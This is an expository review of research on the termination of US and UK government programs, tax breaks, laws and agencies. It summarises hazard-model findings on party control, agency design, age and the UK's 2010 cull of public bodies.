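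Berry and colleagues found that divided government, when no single party controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress, raises the rate at which programs end. This result is harder to explain, because one would expect a divided government to have trouble closing anything. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies are less likely to end under divided government.

Part of the answer may be that programs and agencies end in different ways. Abolishing an agency created by statute takes a new law, which either party can block under divided government. Many programs, however, depend on yearly appropriations and lose their funding unless it is renewed. The two parties have to agree on a budget each year, and small programs are easy to trade away.

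The coding rules probably contribute too. Presidents whose party controls Congress find it easier to reorganise the government, as Jimmy Carter did when he got his Department of Energy in 1977. Under most definitions, a reorganisation like that ends agencies, even though their programs continue elsewhere. This would make agency terminations more common under unified government, but not strictly defined program terminations.

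The finding about programs may also reflect the period more than divided government. From 1971 to 2003, one party held the presidency and both chambers for only seven full years (1977 to 1980, 1993, 1994 and 2003). In six of those years that party was the Democrats, whose majorities had created a large share of the programs. Reagan's first year counts as divided because Democrats kept the House, and 1995 and 1996 count as divided because a Republican Congress faced a Democratic president. Comparing the Carter and early Clinton years with nearly all the others could easily pick up a difference between the parties. Controlling for seat losses removes some of this problem but probably not all, so the finding deserves less confidence than the one about seats.

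### Loans and loan guarantees

The political scientist Kevin Corder had earlier used the same catalog to study only federal programs that lend money or guarantee loans. *Duration models*, his later account of that 2004 study, sets out two opposed predictions. If Downs was right, the hazard should fall from the start. It should instead rise with age if programs *drift*, fitting less and less with what legislators want. This can happen because new members of Congress replace those who created a program, or because its managers take it in directions that Congress never intended.

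Testing this takes some care with the statistical model. A common choice in survival research is the Weibull model, in which the hazard at age t is:

h(t) = αλ^α t^(α−1)

The hazard always rises if α is above 1, always falls if α is below 1, and is constant if α is exactly 1. This model therefore cannot represent a hazard that first rises and then falls. Corder used a more flexible model, the generalized gamma, which allows that pattern and fitted the data best.

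In the data, the risk of termination for credit programs did rise until they were about ten years old, then declined to practically zero. Corder concludes that researchers have made too much of drift, since old programs are unlikely to end. That seems only half right, because a risk that climbs for ten years fits the drift argument and contradicts Downs's. Drift seems to describe a program's first decade well, while Downs's claim seems to fit the decades after it.

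Corder's result is limited by its sample, which includes every credit program that existed in 1974 but leaves out those that had ended before then. Corder also dated a program's end from its last entry in the catalog. A loan program that merged into another might also lose its entry, so some of these endings may be what Berry and colleagues would call mutations. Both studies include the credit programs that began after 1974, so their agreement about old programs is not quite independent confirmation.

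### Tax breaks

A government can pay people to do something or cut their taxes for doing it. Economists call such a tax break a *tax expenditure* because it costs the Treasury money, as a subsidy does. Many observers have assumed that tax breaks are even harder to remove than spending programs, since they don't come up in the yearly budget fights.

Haselswerdt (2014), in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, tested the assumption by adding tax breaks to the Berry, Burden and Howell data. He took the tax breaks' dates from a 2005 list by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. He compared 132 tax breaks with 1,953 other programs, all created between 1974 and 2003, and checked whether each one still existed in each year.

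In Haselswerdt's model, a ten-year-old tax break faces 4.3 times the risk of elimination that an otherwise similar program of the same age does. He reports on LSE's American politics blog that the difference remains when he excludes eliminations made by the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed a great many tax breaks at once and could have produced the whole result.

Most tax breaks still survived. Scholars Strategy Network's *Getting Rid of Tax Breaks is Not Impossible*, a summary for general readers, reports that 68 percent did, so about 42 of the 132 ended. If the tax breaks were observed for nine years, the average for policies in the data, then an average of about 3.5 percent ended each year.

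Haselswerdt's explanation is based on who defends a policy. A spending program has agency employees whose jobs depend on it, while a tax break has no such staff. The Treasury and Internal Revenue Service officials who administer tax breaks often dislike them because they lose revenue and complicate the officials' work. He also suggests that the two tax-writing committees in Congress, which deal with every kind of taxpayer, are harder for one lobby to capture than, for example, the agriculture committees. Tax breaks for companies ended more often than those for individuals, and those that directly helped members of the public lasted longest, which supports the general idea that wide benefits protect a policy.

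But Kasdin (2018), in *Budgeting Rules and Program Outcomes*, found nearly the reverse. Tax expenditures lasted longest, followed by *mandatory* programs, whose spending is set automatically by a permanent law, and *discretionary* programs, which need a new appropriation every year. Kasdin also found that science programs were less durable than others, as were health and income-support programs that began after 1976.

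The choice of tax breaks could explain some of the disagreement. Haselswerdt left out those that existed before 1974, which include some of the largest and most entrenched. The largest in 2004, according to GAO, was the exclusion for employer-provided health insurance, which dates from the middle of the twentieth century. Including such long-surviving tax breaks would make tax breaks look more durable, just as Kaufman's list of old agencies made agencies look more durable. Haselswerdt's design is more relevant to new tax breaks. Still, two published studies reached opposite results, so it would be unwise to treat his 4.3 as settled.

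### Repeals of major laws

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa took a standard list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress formally repealed any part of each one. According to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), the chance of repeal rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then declines. Corder found almost the same pattern in separate data on loan programs.

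In this study, repealing one provision of a law is enough to count as a repeal. Ragusa used the model to make a forecast for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, which he guessed had about 1,300 provisions. He put the chance of at least some repeal in the next Congress at 52 percent if Republicans won only the House, which they did. Within months, Congress repealed a section that made businesses file extra tax forms, a change that many Democrats also wanted. The forecast was right, although the repeal left almost all of the law in place. Republicans tried to repeal much more of it in 2017, when they controlled the presidency and both chambers, but failed.

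A later study used a much higher bar, counting only major repeals. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Birkhead and Ragusa (2015) searched old newspapers and reference books and found 89 such repeals between 1877 and 2012, or 1.3 per two-year Congress. This is a count and not a hazard rate, because it isn't divided by the number of major laws in force. It does show that major repeals are ordinary events.

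The repeals cluster in periods when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long time in the minority, and each condition strengthens the effect of the other. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that for the Republicans who took over in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208 percent increase). For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, more unity made no difference, presumably because such a party has few laws left that it wants to undo. Tax laws are among the most likely to be repealed, which gives Haselswerdt some support, and laws passed for a war are often repealed soon after it ends.

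Divided government lowered the hazard of repeal by an estimated 25 percent in Ragusa's earlier study. In this respect, laws resemble agencies rather than programs. This is what one would expect if the way something is ended matters, since a repeal requires a new law and ending a yearly appropriation does not. The Republican majorities of 1995 to 2000 still repealed several major laws while a Democrat was president, including parts of the Glass-Steagall Act, the Depression-era law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

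### How many programs are there now?

Nobody knows how many programs the federal government runs. Since 2011 the law has required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to publish a list of them all. GAO's audit *Federal Programs* (March 2026) examined the January 2025 version, which has 2,623 entries. Of these, 2,448 are financial assistance programs, the kind that Berry and colleagues counted, and 174 are tax breaks. The remaining entry is interest on the national debt.

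The list is still far from complete. Excluding tax breaks, it covers $5.9 trillion of the $9.7 trillion the government committed in fiscal year 2024, or about 61 percent. It omits defence, foreign aid, regulation, government purchasing and services that agencies provide directly. The old catalog had much the same gaps. GAO found that OMB had fully met only 7 of the 20 legal requirements. OMB did not answer when the auditors asked which kinds of program it still had to add.

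Programs are hard to count partly because officials have never agreed on what one program is. In 2013 OMB let 24 agencies make their own lists. Some agencies followed their budgets and others their organisation charts, and together they listed 1,524 programs. When GAO searched those lists for 158 science and mathematics education programs it already knew of, it could identify only 51. The rise from 1,524 to 2,623 programs therefore shows almost nothing about whether the government grew.

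The lack of an archive of past program lists is the biggest obstacle to measuring how often programs end. OMB published a list of nearly 2,400 assistance programs in February 2024, then replaced it in January 2025 without keeping the old version on its website, although the law requires it to. If 1 percent of programs ended each year, about 24 would have ended between the two versions. The total rose slightly, but that could mean 50 programs were added and none ended, or 100 were added and 50 ended. The current list alone doesn't show which programs have ended, because some that have are still on it. GAO noticed at least four listed tax breaks that no longer seem to be active.

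## Which agencies are closed, and when?

Closed agencies are easier to trace than closed programs because the federal government's official handbook lists them. Six studies have used this record to determine which agencies close and at what age, but they rest on only three sets of data. Lewis's 2002 article, another article of his and one he wrote with Daniel Carpenter all analyse agencies that began between 1946 and 1997. The study of New Deal organisations has its own list of 63, and two later studies share a set of 142 independent agencies. Agreement between studies that share data is not independent confirmation.

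### When the other party takes over

Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, after twenty years of Democratic presidents. His agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its work to two other agencies. The bureau's predictions of cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress, the conservative Farm Bureau Federation had consistently opposed it, and Southern conservatives resented how one of its Mississippi surveys had touched on race. Lewis uses the case to illustrate his main argument that people who opposed an agency from the start try to close it once they gain power.

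Even after a scandal, the parties tend to disagree about what to do with an agency. In 1950 and 1951 congressional investigators examined loans made by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, and both parties agreed that outsiders had too much influence over the lending. But the Democrats wanted to reorganise the agency under a single administrator, while the Republicans wanted to abolish it.

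To measure the effect of politics, Lewis used a *Cox model*, which estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the hazard rate. It starts from a baseline rate, h₀(t), which can vary with an agency's age in any way at all:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x describes the agency or the year, usually as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each b is a coefficient that the model estimates from the data. The hazard ratio is exp(b). For example, one x is 1 if the president belongs to a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. Its coefficient is 0.52, so the hazard ratio is exp(0.52), or about 1.7. An agency with a 3 percent chance of closing in a given year when the parties match would have a chance of about 5 percent when they differ.

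Converting his other coefficients in the same way, and using his standard errors for the ranges, gives:

| Circumstance | Hazard ratio | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| President from a different party than at creation | 1.7 | 1.2–2.3 |
| House majority from a different party than at creation | 1.3 | 0.9–1.8 |
| Unified government | 2.0 | 1.4–2.7 |
| War | 2.6 | 1.9–3.6 |
| Republican president | 1.5 | 1.1–1.9 |
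| Temporary by design | 3.7 | 1.9–7.0 |
| Created by statute | 0.48 | 0.37–0.63 |
| Own line in the federal budget | 0.87 | 0.67–1.1 |

The ranges for having a separate budget line, which Lewis used as a rough measure of an agency's size, and for a change of House majority both include 1, so they are compatible with no effect. The evidence for a House effect is even weaker in a second version of the model, which adds a term for a complete change of party control, and where the ratio drops to 0.87. When Lewis replaced party labels with scores for how liberal or conservative politicians were, a large shift in the presidency raised the hazard by 46 percent, and a shift in the House raised it by only 4 percent. The estimated House effect may be small partly because Republicans held the House in only seven of the 52 years, which left little variation in House control to analyze.

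A new House majority seems to matter mainly when other political conditions change too. Lewis writes that the hazard of termination rises by 236 percent when an agency faces a hostile president and a hostile House under unified government. He seems to have added the separate percentage increases, but hazard ratios multiply. The four coefficients sum to 1.58, and exp(1.58) is about 4.9, so the increase is almost 390 percent.

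Even the corrected figure partly reflects the effect of unified government itself, which many of these agencies also had when they were new. The ratio is about 2.8 when the comparison is with an agency whose founding party still controls everything. Lewis estimates that agencies that go from one party's full control to the other's are about 20 percent less likely to survive for 10 years.

The result for war is large, but eleven of the sixteen war years in the data are from the Vietnam War, which Lewis dates from 1965 to 1975. He suggests that presidents rearrange agencies to support a war effort, but that cannot explain every closure in those years. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which Carpenter and Lewis mention as an example, replaced four older agencies in 1973, and this had little to do with Vietnam. The result probably also reflects other reorganisations of the same decade.

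Creation by statute roughly halves an agency's risk of being closed at any given time. Closing such an agency usually takes another law, and the agency tends to have more supporters in Congress because one committee wrote its law and another sets its budget. Kaufman had found no difference between statutory and other agencies.

### Learning from rare failures

The Cox model does not specify the baseline rate, so it does not test whether agencies become less likely to be closed as they age. Carpenter and Lewis addressed that question with a theory about a politician who has created an agency and must decide whether to keep it.

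She knows how much trouble the average agency causes, but not how much this one will cause. An agency can *fail*, by botching a task that both it and she wanted done, or *defect*, by doing something she did not want. She rarely learns of either, because agencies take many small actions that nobody reports. The press also seldom writes about an agency that is doing its job.

Carpenter and Lewis treat failures and defections as *Poisson processes*, meaning independent events that happen at a steady average rate. If an agency averages r such events a year, the chance that it has none in t years is exp(−rt). Suppose a bad agency averages one every five years and a good one averages one every twenty. After two years, the bad agency still has a 67 percent chance of a clean record, against 90 percent for the good one, so a clean record is weak evidence of quality. After ten years the chances are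 14 and 61 percent. Because these events are infrequent, the politician learns slowly whether an agency is good or bad.

Closing the agency costs money and political effort, and she can hardly ever recreate it afterwards. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, since the next few years may show that the agency was fine and the early trouble was bad luck. Carpenter and Lewis show that her best policy is to keep a running total:

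S(t) = harm so far − (harm the average agency does in a year × t)

She should close the agency the first time S(t) rises above a threshold:

threshold = cost of closing + value of waiting

For example, suppose the average agency does 1 unit of harm a year and the threshold is 5. If an agency has a scandal that does 3 units of harm in its second year, its total is 3 − 2 = 1, and she keeps it. If another scandal does 7 units of harm in its fourth year, the total is 10 − 4 = 6, and she closes it. An agency that has no scandals for 20 years has a total of −20, so she would then close it only after a disaster that did more than 25 units of harm.

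This leads to their first prediction, that the risk of closure should be close to zero at the start, because almost nothing has happened yet to judge an agency by. The risk should rise as it becomes clear which agencies are bad, then fall, because most of the bad ones have been closed and the others have built up good records. Some agencies never reach the threshold for closure.

The second prediction is that high deficits should protect agencies by raising the threshold for closure, because a government with a large deficit can least afford the short-run cost of closing an agency. One might expect the opposite, since politicians usually defend closures as a way to save money. Divided government should also protect agencies, because the parties have to bargain over each closure.

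### How risk changes with age

Downs claimed that an agency's risk of being closed is highest at birth and only falls after that. Theories of how politicians design agencies imply instead that a new agency is safe while the coalition that created it holds power, and becomes more likely to be closed as that coalition breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis compared these claims with their own using the postwar agencies, excluding temporary ones.

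A simple graph of the hazard by age begins above zero, peaks at about five years and then declines unevenly, with another bump at 28 years, when few agencies were left to count. In a log-logistic model, the hazard rises and then falls if the shape parameter is below 1, and only falls if it is above 1. The fitted parameter was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, which clearly favours a rise and then a fall.

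A more flexible model, with a separate term for each of the first twenty years, shows a less regular pattern. The odds of closure were about twice as high in year five as in year one, but the difference is barely significant at the 10 percent level. The odds in year two were as high as in year five. They were lower in years 9, 10, 13, 14 and 16, and about as high in years 18 and 19 as in year five, although the estimates for those two late years are imprecise.

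The age at which agencies are most likely to be terminated is uncertain. Carpenter and Lewis give five years in their summary and 12 in their conclusion, and estimates from their models range from two to 12 years.

The data on 142 independent agencies, which cover 1933 to 2011, give a clearer picture. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) found that the hazard of termination was highest between the ages of three and nine, at about 3.3 times its level before age three, and dropped back after nine. Some of these agencies are also in the postwar data, so this support is only partly independent, but it makes an early period of safety more believable.

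Downs was therefore roughly right, except about the first few years. Carpenter and Lewis describe the hazard as "generally decreasing". The risk for the federal loan programs that Kevin Corder studied followed a similar curve but peaked later, at about ten years.

Learning may not be what produces the curve. Carpenter and Lewis concede that the same rise and fall would appear if an agency lost its original supporters first and won new ones among its clients later. They control for changes of party, but an agency's coalition can also change in other ways. They propose a sharper test, which would check whether closures follow soon after scandals and other visible failures, as their theory predicts. They did not run it because it would need records of scandals, hearings and press reports.

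The evidence on deficits is weaker. In Carpenter and Lewis's main Cox model, a budget balance $100 billion better, in 1995 dollars, raises the hazard of termination by about 50 percent, as they predicted. But governments with money to spend also create large new agencies that absorb older ones. When they added the number of new agencies each year to the model, the budget's effect shrank to about a quarter of its size and was no longer significant. In their two other models it stayed close to significant. These data don't establish that deficits protect agencies, but they show no sign that deficits endanger them.

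### Agencies that Congress shields from the president

In the 1930s Senator Harry Truman argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission should regulate the country's waterways, because a cabinet department would be too open to political interference. "Transportation should be no political football," he told the Senate. As president, he complained that transport policy was fragmented and came to support a single department that he could direct.

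Congress often shields an agency in this way when it does not trust current or future presidents. The protection matters only if it lasts, and a later Congress can repeal it. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used his postwar data to test whether shielded agencies survive longer, looking at five kinds of protection.

| Protection | Effect on the president's power | Hazard ratio |
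|---|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | Cannot usually close it by order | 0.54 |
| Exempt from reorganisation plans | Cannot abolish it through a plan that takes effect unless Congress objects | 0.10 |
| Exempt from normal budget review | Has less control over its budget request | 0.30 |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | Cannot freely replace them | 0.63 |
| Limit on leaders from one party | Cannot fill it with allies | 0.46 |

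All five ratios are below 1, but some are less reliable than they look. Lewis warns that only one agency exempt from reorganisation plans, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, ended during the period, so the 0.10 is probably too low. He also could not tell which agencies were exempt from budget review from the start and which became exempt later. Agencies that last longer have more chances to gain this exemption, which would make it seem more protective than it is. The last two results are significant only at the 10 percent level, in tests for an effect in one direction.

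Lewis's explanation is that Congress likes what these agencies do. Presidents differ sharply, while the views of the typical member of Congress change slowly, so an agency that the president cannot control should stay closer to what Congress wants. Another possible explanation is that some of the protections make closure harder. Fixed terms and party limits do little to make closure harder, so their effect is his best evidence for the first explanation. However, the effects of these two protections are among his less certain results, and he had no direct measure of what policies the agencies followed.

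This kind of protection did not save the Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for Congress and was exempt from the president's budget review. Many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects such as health care, according to Carpenter and Lewis, and they closed it after they won Congress.

Running an agency through a commission instead of a single head seems to make termination more likely. Lewis found that it doubles the hazard, all else equal, and he suggests that commissions are easy targets because of their reputation for being slow and inefficient. However, most bodies with fixed terms and party limits are commissions. Multiplying the three hazard ratios gives 0.58, so a commission with both protections is safer than a single-headed agency with neither.

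Regulators also last longer. Lewis estimates that they have a 48 percent chance of surviving for fifty years, compared with 25 percent for other agencies. When the model accounts for function and design, agencies are no longer at greater risk under Republican presidents (the hazard ratio falls to 0.9), but the hazard is still 65 percent higher under a president from the party opposed to the agency's founder.

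### The New Deal organisations

Postwar agencies began under very different conditions, which makes them hard to compare. Boin and colleagues reduced this problem by studying organisations that all began in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, with a Democratic Congress and an economic crisis. They found that the effect of design changed as the organisations aged, although they had expected it to be constant, as it is in Lewis's models.

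Boards and commissions were more likely to be closed than other organisations until about age 6.5, and less likely after that. The estimates imply that their closure rate was almost nine times that of other organisations at age two and about an eighth of it at age 20. Organisations outside the existing bureaucracy followed the same pattern, with the change at about 5.5 years. The size of these effects is hard to take literally because the estimates are based on only 47 closures.

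The reversal could occur even if commissions do not become a better design with time. If commissions vary more in quality than other organisations, the weak ones close early and the strong ones remain. Boin and colleagues write in their conclusion that design may protect organisations early on and work against them later, but they found the opposite for boards and for independence.

In the New Deal study, a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of the organisations that ended, while Republicans abolished only 15 percent, or about seven. Ronald Reagan, who promised to cut the bureaucracy, abolished none. This is consistent with the higher risk under an unfriendly president, since Democrats held power for most of the years when these organisations were young and vulnerable. But it shows that a party often closes agencies it created, sometimes because the emergency is over or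 because it wants to organise the work differently.

### Where the results on design conflict

A third comparison uses the same 142 independent agencies. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) included several design features in their models, including a *sunset clause*, which gives an agency a planned end.

| Feature | Postwar agencies | New Deal organisations | 142 independent agencies |
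|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute halves the hazard | No clear effect | Each step down in legal basis raises it 1.6 times |
| Temporary by design, or sunset clause | 3.7 times higher | No clear effect | 2.7 times higher |
| Board or commission | 2.0 times higher | Higher at first, then lower | No clear effect |
| Small budget | No clear effect | Not tested | 3.2 times higher |

The New Deal results on statutes and sunset clauses conflict less with the others than they appear to in the table. Only 11 of the 63 organisations had a sunset clause, and the 95 percent range for its effect is 0.7 to 4.0, which includes the ratios from both of the other groups. The range for creation by law is about 0.5 to 4.1. The study was too small to detect effects of the size Lewis found, so it gives little reason to doubt those findings.

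The results for commissions differ partly because Lewis separated the effect of being a commission from the effects of the fixed terms and party limits that usually come with it, while the other two groups of researchers did not. His combined ratio of 0.58 for a commission with both protections is close to the 0.67 that Boin and colleagues estimated for boards among the 142 agencies, although their estimate is not statistically significant.

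The studies also measure legal basis and size differently. Boin and colleagues ranked each agency's legal basis in four steps, from an act of Congress down to a departmental order. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies based on a departmental order lasted somewhat longer than those based only on an executive order, so the ranking may have these two in the wrong order. Boin and colleagues measured size by comparing the quarter of agencies with the smallest budgets with the rest, which could reveal a higher risk of closure for very small agencies that a model assuming a straight-line effect of budget would miss.

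The coding rules differ too. Lewis counted the National Archives and Records Service as a new agency, but van Witteloostuijn and colleagues counted it as a continuation of the old National Archives because it kept the same leader, staff and building. They point out that a rule like Lewis's leads to higher counts of both creations and terminations.

### Does it help an agency to adapt?

Kaufman suspected that agencies survive by adapting, and many later writers on public administration agreed. Organisational ecologists, who mostly study businesses, argue instead that change is risky and that organisations last longer if they stay as they are. Boin and colleagues compared these views by tracking the mission statements of the 142 agencies in the handbook from year to year. Forty-two agencies never changed their statements, and 13 changed theirs at least 20 times.

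Neither view found much support. Adding purposes to an agency's mission, removing them, and leaving the mission unchanged all had no significant effect on the hazard of termination.

The timing of a change mattered much more. When an agency changed its mission in the year before a new law affected it, its hazard of termination was 7.4 times higher, and when it did so within the two years before, 4.1 times higher. When it changed in the two years after a new law, the hazard was about an eighth as high. Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency does best to wait for instructions from Congress and then follow them. They suggest that changing early makes an agency look as if it has problems.

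There are good reasons to be cautious about that advice. The published correlations imply that the evidence of higher risk comes from only about five of the 74 closures. A mission change counts as early only if a law follows it, which nobody can know when the change is made. An agency in trouble may rewrite its mission to save itself, and Congress may then step in because of the same trouble. The early change would then be a result of the trouble rather than the cause of the higher risk. Similarly, an agency that adapts after a new law is one that Congress has just chosen to keep, so its good prospects may have little to do with adapting.

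### Do agencies crowd each other out?

Crowding may also make agencies more likely to close, an idea that comes from organisational ecology. A neighbourhood can support only so many restaurants, so once it has too many, each new one makes another more likely to close. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues argue that public agencies compete in a similar way for money and politicians' support. They predicted that the risk of closure would fall as a small population of agencies grew, then rise once it became crowded.

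The number of independent agencies in the data varied between 47 and 75. The risk of termination was lowest when there were 66. The count reached that level in 1973 and has stayed above it since.

Crowding explains the smaller part of this result. Their coefficients imply that going from 66 agencies to 75 multiplies the hazard by about 1.5, while going from 66 down to 47 multiplies it by about five. Agencies were most likely to be closed when there were few of them, which happened only before 1973. Something else about those decades could be responsible, such as the closing of emergency bodies from the Depression and the Second World War. The estimate for the rise above 66 is also not quite significant at the usual level in a two-sided test.

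They also found that crowding becomes dangerous almost entirely after the president who created an agency has left office. In this version of the model, going from 70 agencies to 75 multiplies the hazard by 23, which is too large to believe. But the basic idea is plausible, and it suggests another reason why risk peaks between the ages of three and nine. Only Franklin Roosevelt has served more than eight years as president, so most agencies lose their founder's protection while still young.

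In the postwar data, Carpenter and Lewis found that each new agency created in a year went with a hazard about 8 percent higher. That could be a sign of crowding, but it could also mean that governments often close old agencies to combine them into new ones. Lewis had found that the hazard was about 3 percent lower for each agency by which the total grew in a year, and he took this as evidence against competition. But he measured growth as the number of agencies created minus the number closed, so closures themselves lowered his measure of growth.

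## Do agencies last longer in other countries?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the United States, where voters choose the president and Congress separately and each can block the other. Most democracies are parliamentary. Their cabinets stay in office because a majority of legislators support them, so a cabinet that wants to close an agency usually has the votes.

### Fewer vetoes

Political scientists use the term *veto player* for anyone who must agree to a change before it can happen. The House, the Senate and the president are normally all veto players when an American agency created by statute is to be abolished. A British government with a majority controls the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can delay its bills but rarely stops them. As one witness told a committee of the UK Parliament, "we do not have a constitutional settlement that has competing centres of power".

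*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) argues that British agencies should be short-lived if the American findings apply to them. Two large parties alternate in power, so most agencies will eventually face a government that never wanted them.

This would be a problem for governments too, because they often create agencies to make their promises believable. A company that builds a water treatment plant needs decades to earn its money back, and it worries that ministers will force prices down before an election. An independent regulator reassures the company only if ministers can't easily abolish the regulator. Greasley and Hanretty therefore expected governments to spare the agencies whose credibility was most useful to them.

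### Executive agencies

The easiest British bodies to close are probably the *executive agencies*, which deliver services such as benefit payments. The 1988 *Next Steps* report, commissioned by Margaret Thatcher, recommended creating them to separate running services from making policy. Each has a chief executive and performance targets but usually remains legally part of its department. Ministers can create one without a new law, and Parliament has no formal chance to veto its closure.

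Britain created 217 executive agencies between 1988 and 2010, and about 131 of them had ended by 2010 (James, Moseley and colleagues, 2011, *Agencification in the UK*). The number in operation rose from none to 139 in 1998, then fell to about 125 in 2006 and 90 in 2010. Those totals imply roughly 2,200 agency-years, so about 6 percent of the agencies ended each year, a half-life of about 12 years.

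When these agencies ended, very little of their work stopped. Thirty-seven percent merged into a new agency, 26 percent passed their functions to another public body or a department, 18 percent changed their legal form, 12 percent were privatised and 5 percent were replaced. Only 2 percent, or about three agencies, had their functions eliminated. That is about 0.1 percent a year, even lower than the rate in Kaufman's study.

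*The Politics of Agency Death*, a later study by the same research group (James, Petrovsky and colleagues), followed executive agencies from 1989 to 2012, by which time 72 percent had ended. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and did so more often when an agency was getting a lot of media attention. This is probably because ministers want to make their mark, and reorganising a little-known agency does little for their reputation.

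Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. This agrees with the American finding that program grades did not affect which programs ended. But targets are a poor measure of performance. James and colleagues report that 88 percent of agencies surveyed in the late 1990s were performing satisfactorily or better against their targets, which leaves few failures to study. About 60 percent of the targets in the newer agencies changed every year. Ministers may therefore have closed some agencies for failures that the targets did not capture.

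Agencies that relied less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat less likely to be closed. Some executive agencies earn most of their income from customers, so closing them saves the Treasury little.

### Regulators, advisers and other public bodies

Greasley and Hanretty studied bodies meant to have some independence from ministers. Most are *non-departmental public bodies*, which range from large regulators to small committees of experts. The study also includes public corporations, such as the broadcaster Channel 4, and departments with no minister in charge. It leaves out executive agencies.

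Britain has no official list of closed bodies like the one in the American handbook, so the researchers treated a body as ended if it was missing from two consecutive editions of an annual government directory, then checked parliamentary records and newspapers. They found 420 endings among 723 bodies between 1985 and 2008. Over 5,713 body-years, that is 7.4 percent a year, about twice the rate Lewis found for American agencies. The half-life of the British bodies was just over nine years.

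They classified each body by its main purpose. In any given year, regulators were half as likely to end as bodies that represented consumers or other groups. The published range for this ratio, 0.10 to 0.91, seems to come from adding the coefficient's margin of error directly to the ratio. Converting the ends of the coefficient's range instead gives 0.34 to 0.75, so the finding is more secure than the published range implies. Bodies that gave expert advice or made decisions that had to look impartial, such as awarding arts grants, had ratios of about 0.75, but these results are borderline significant.

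The Food Standards Agency shows how credibility can protect a body. The Labour government set it up in 2000 after a decade of food scares, partly because the old agriculture ministry had to both promote farming and police food safety. In 2010 the press reported that the new coalition government was considering abolishing it. The agency survived, but it lost responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food was what it was sold as. When horse meat turned up in beef ready meals a few years later, the government's auditors and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

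Surprisingly, the study found that a body's chances of survival did not depend on the political distance between the current government and the one that had created it. The hazard ratio was 1.00 for each standard deviation of distance, with a range of 0.89 to 1.12. In the comparable American result, the hazard was 1.7 times higher when the president's party changed.

Greasley and Hanretty suggest three reasons. British governments may not design agencies to carry on their own policies, so their successors have less to undo. Each party may avoid closing the other's agencies because it expects the other to retaliate later. Or agencies may adjust to a new government well enough that closing them would be pointless.

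The way the study measured distance could also explain some of it. The study placed each government on a left-right scale by analysing its budget speeches, so the distance could change a good deal while the same party stayed in power. The party in power changed only once during the period, in 1997. The study is therefore good evidence that drift along this scale did not endanger agencies, but much weaker evidence about whether a change of party did.

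It also fits the results for executive agencies better than it first appears to. British ministers change jobs far more often than the governing party changes, so an agency may lose its founder within a few years even if the same party stays in office. In the American data on independent agencies, crowding raised the risk of termination mainly after the founding president had left. The important factor in both countries may be whether the people who created an agency are still in charge of it.

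The effect of government debt is weaker than the article's summary suggests. The summary states that heavily indebted governments close more agencies, but in the full model the effect depends on a body's age. For a politically average government, one standard deviation more debt (about 5 percent of national income) raises the risk of closure only between the ages of about three and seven, and by 6 percent at most. At other ages, more debt is associated with a lower risk, which is closer to what Carpenter and Lewis predicted. Under left-wing governments the effect is larger, about 19 percent for a five-year-old body. Kuipers and colleagues, however, report that budget pressure raised the risk for executive agencies.

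### The cull of 2010

All three main British parties promised to cut public bodies in their 2010 election manifestos. The coalition that the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats formed after the election reviewed 904 bodies, asking whether each one's work was still needed and, if so, whether it had to be done at arm's length from ministers. Parliament then passed the Public Bodies Act 2011, which removed much of the protection that 285 listed bodies had by letting ministers abolish or change them by order, after consultation and some parliamentary scrutiny.

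The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies 2015* (2016) gives the final results. The government abolished 195 bodies and merged another 169 into 68, leaving 296 fewer than at the start. It kept 530, substantially reforming 132 of them, and ten cases were still pending. The number of bodies fell by 32.7 percent, slightly less than the "over a third" that the Cabinet Office claimed.

More than half of the bodies that had gone by the end of 2013 were advisory committees, according to figures in the National Audit Office's *Progress on public bodies reform* (2014). The number of advisory committees fell from 288 to 131, while the number of executive bodies, which have their own staff and budgets, fell from 210 to 145. This implies that executive bodies disappeared at about half the rate of advisory ones, much as Greasley and Hanretty found for earlier decades.

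The cull's closure rate depends heavily on what counts as a closure. The table dates the program from the election to March 2015, a period of 4.9 years.

| What counts as an ending | Bodies | Share of 904 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work stopped | 89 | 10% | 2.1% |
| The government abolished the body | 195 | 22% | 5.0% |
| Abolished, or lost through a merger | 296 | 33% | 8.1% |
| Abolished, or took part in a merger | 364 | 40% | 10.5% |

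The first row is close to the rule that Berry, Burden and Howell used for programs, and the last to the one that Boin and colleagues used for New Deal organisations. The highest rate is five times the lowest. (The 89 may include up to eight cases from later reviews or from outside the original list, so the true gap could be slightly wider.)

The cull sped up closures in a country where such bodies already ended often. The 904 bodies included 148 prison and immigration monitoring boards, all of which survived, and 164 local drainage boards. By the end of 2013, 242 of the other 592 had gone, or about 15 percent a year. That is twice the rate Greasley and Hanretty found for 1985 to 2008, even though their figures included changes of name and the figures for the cull did not. A two-party coalition carried out the cull, so needing a second party's agreement did not prevent it.

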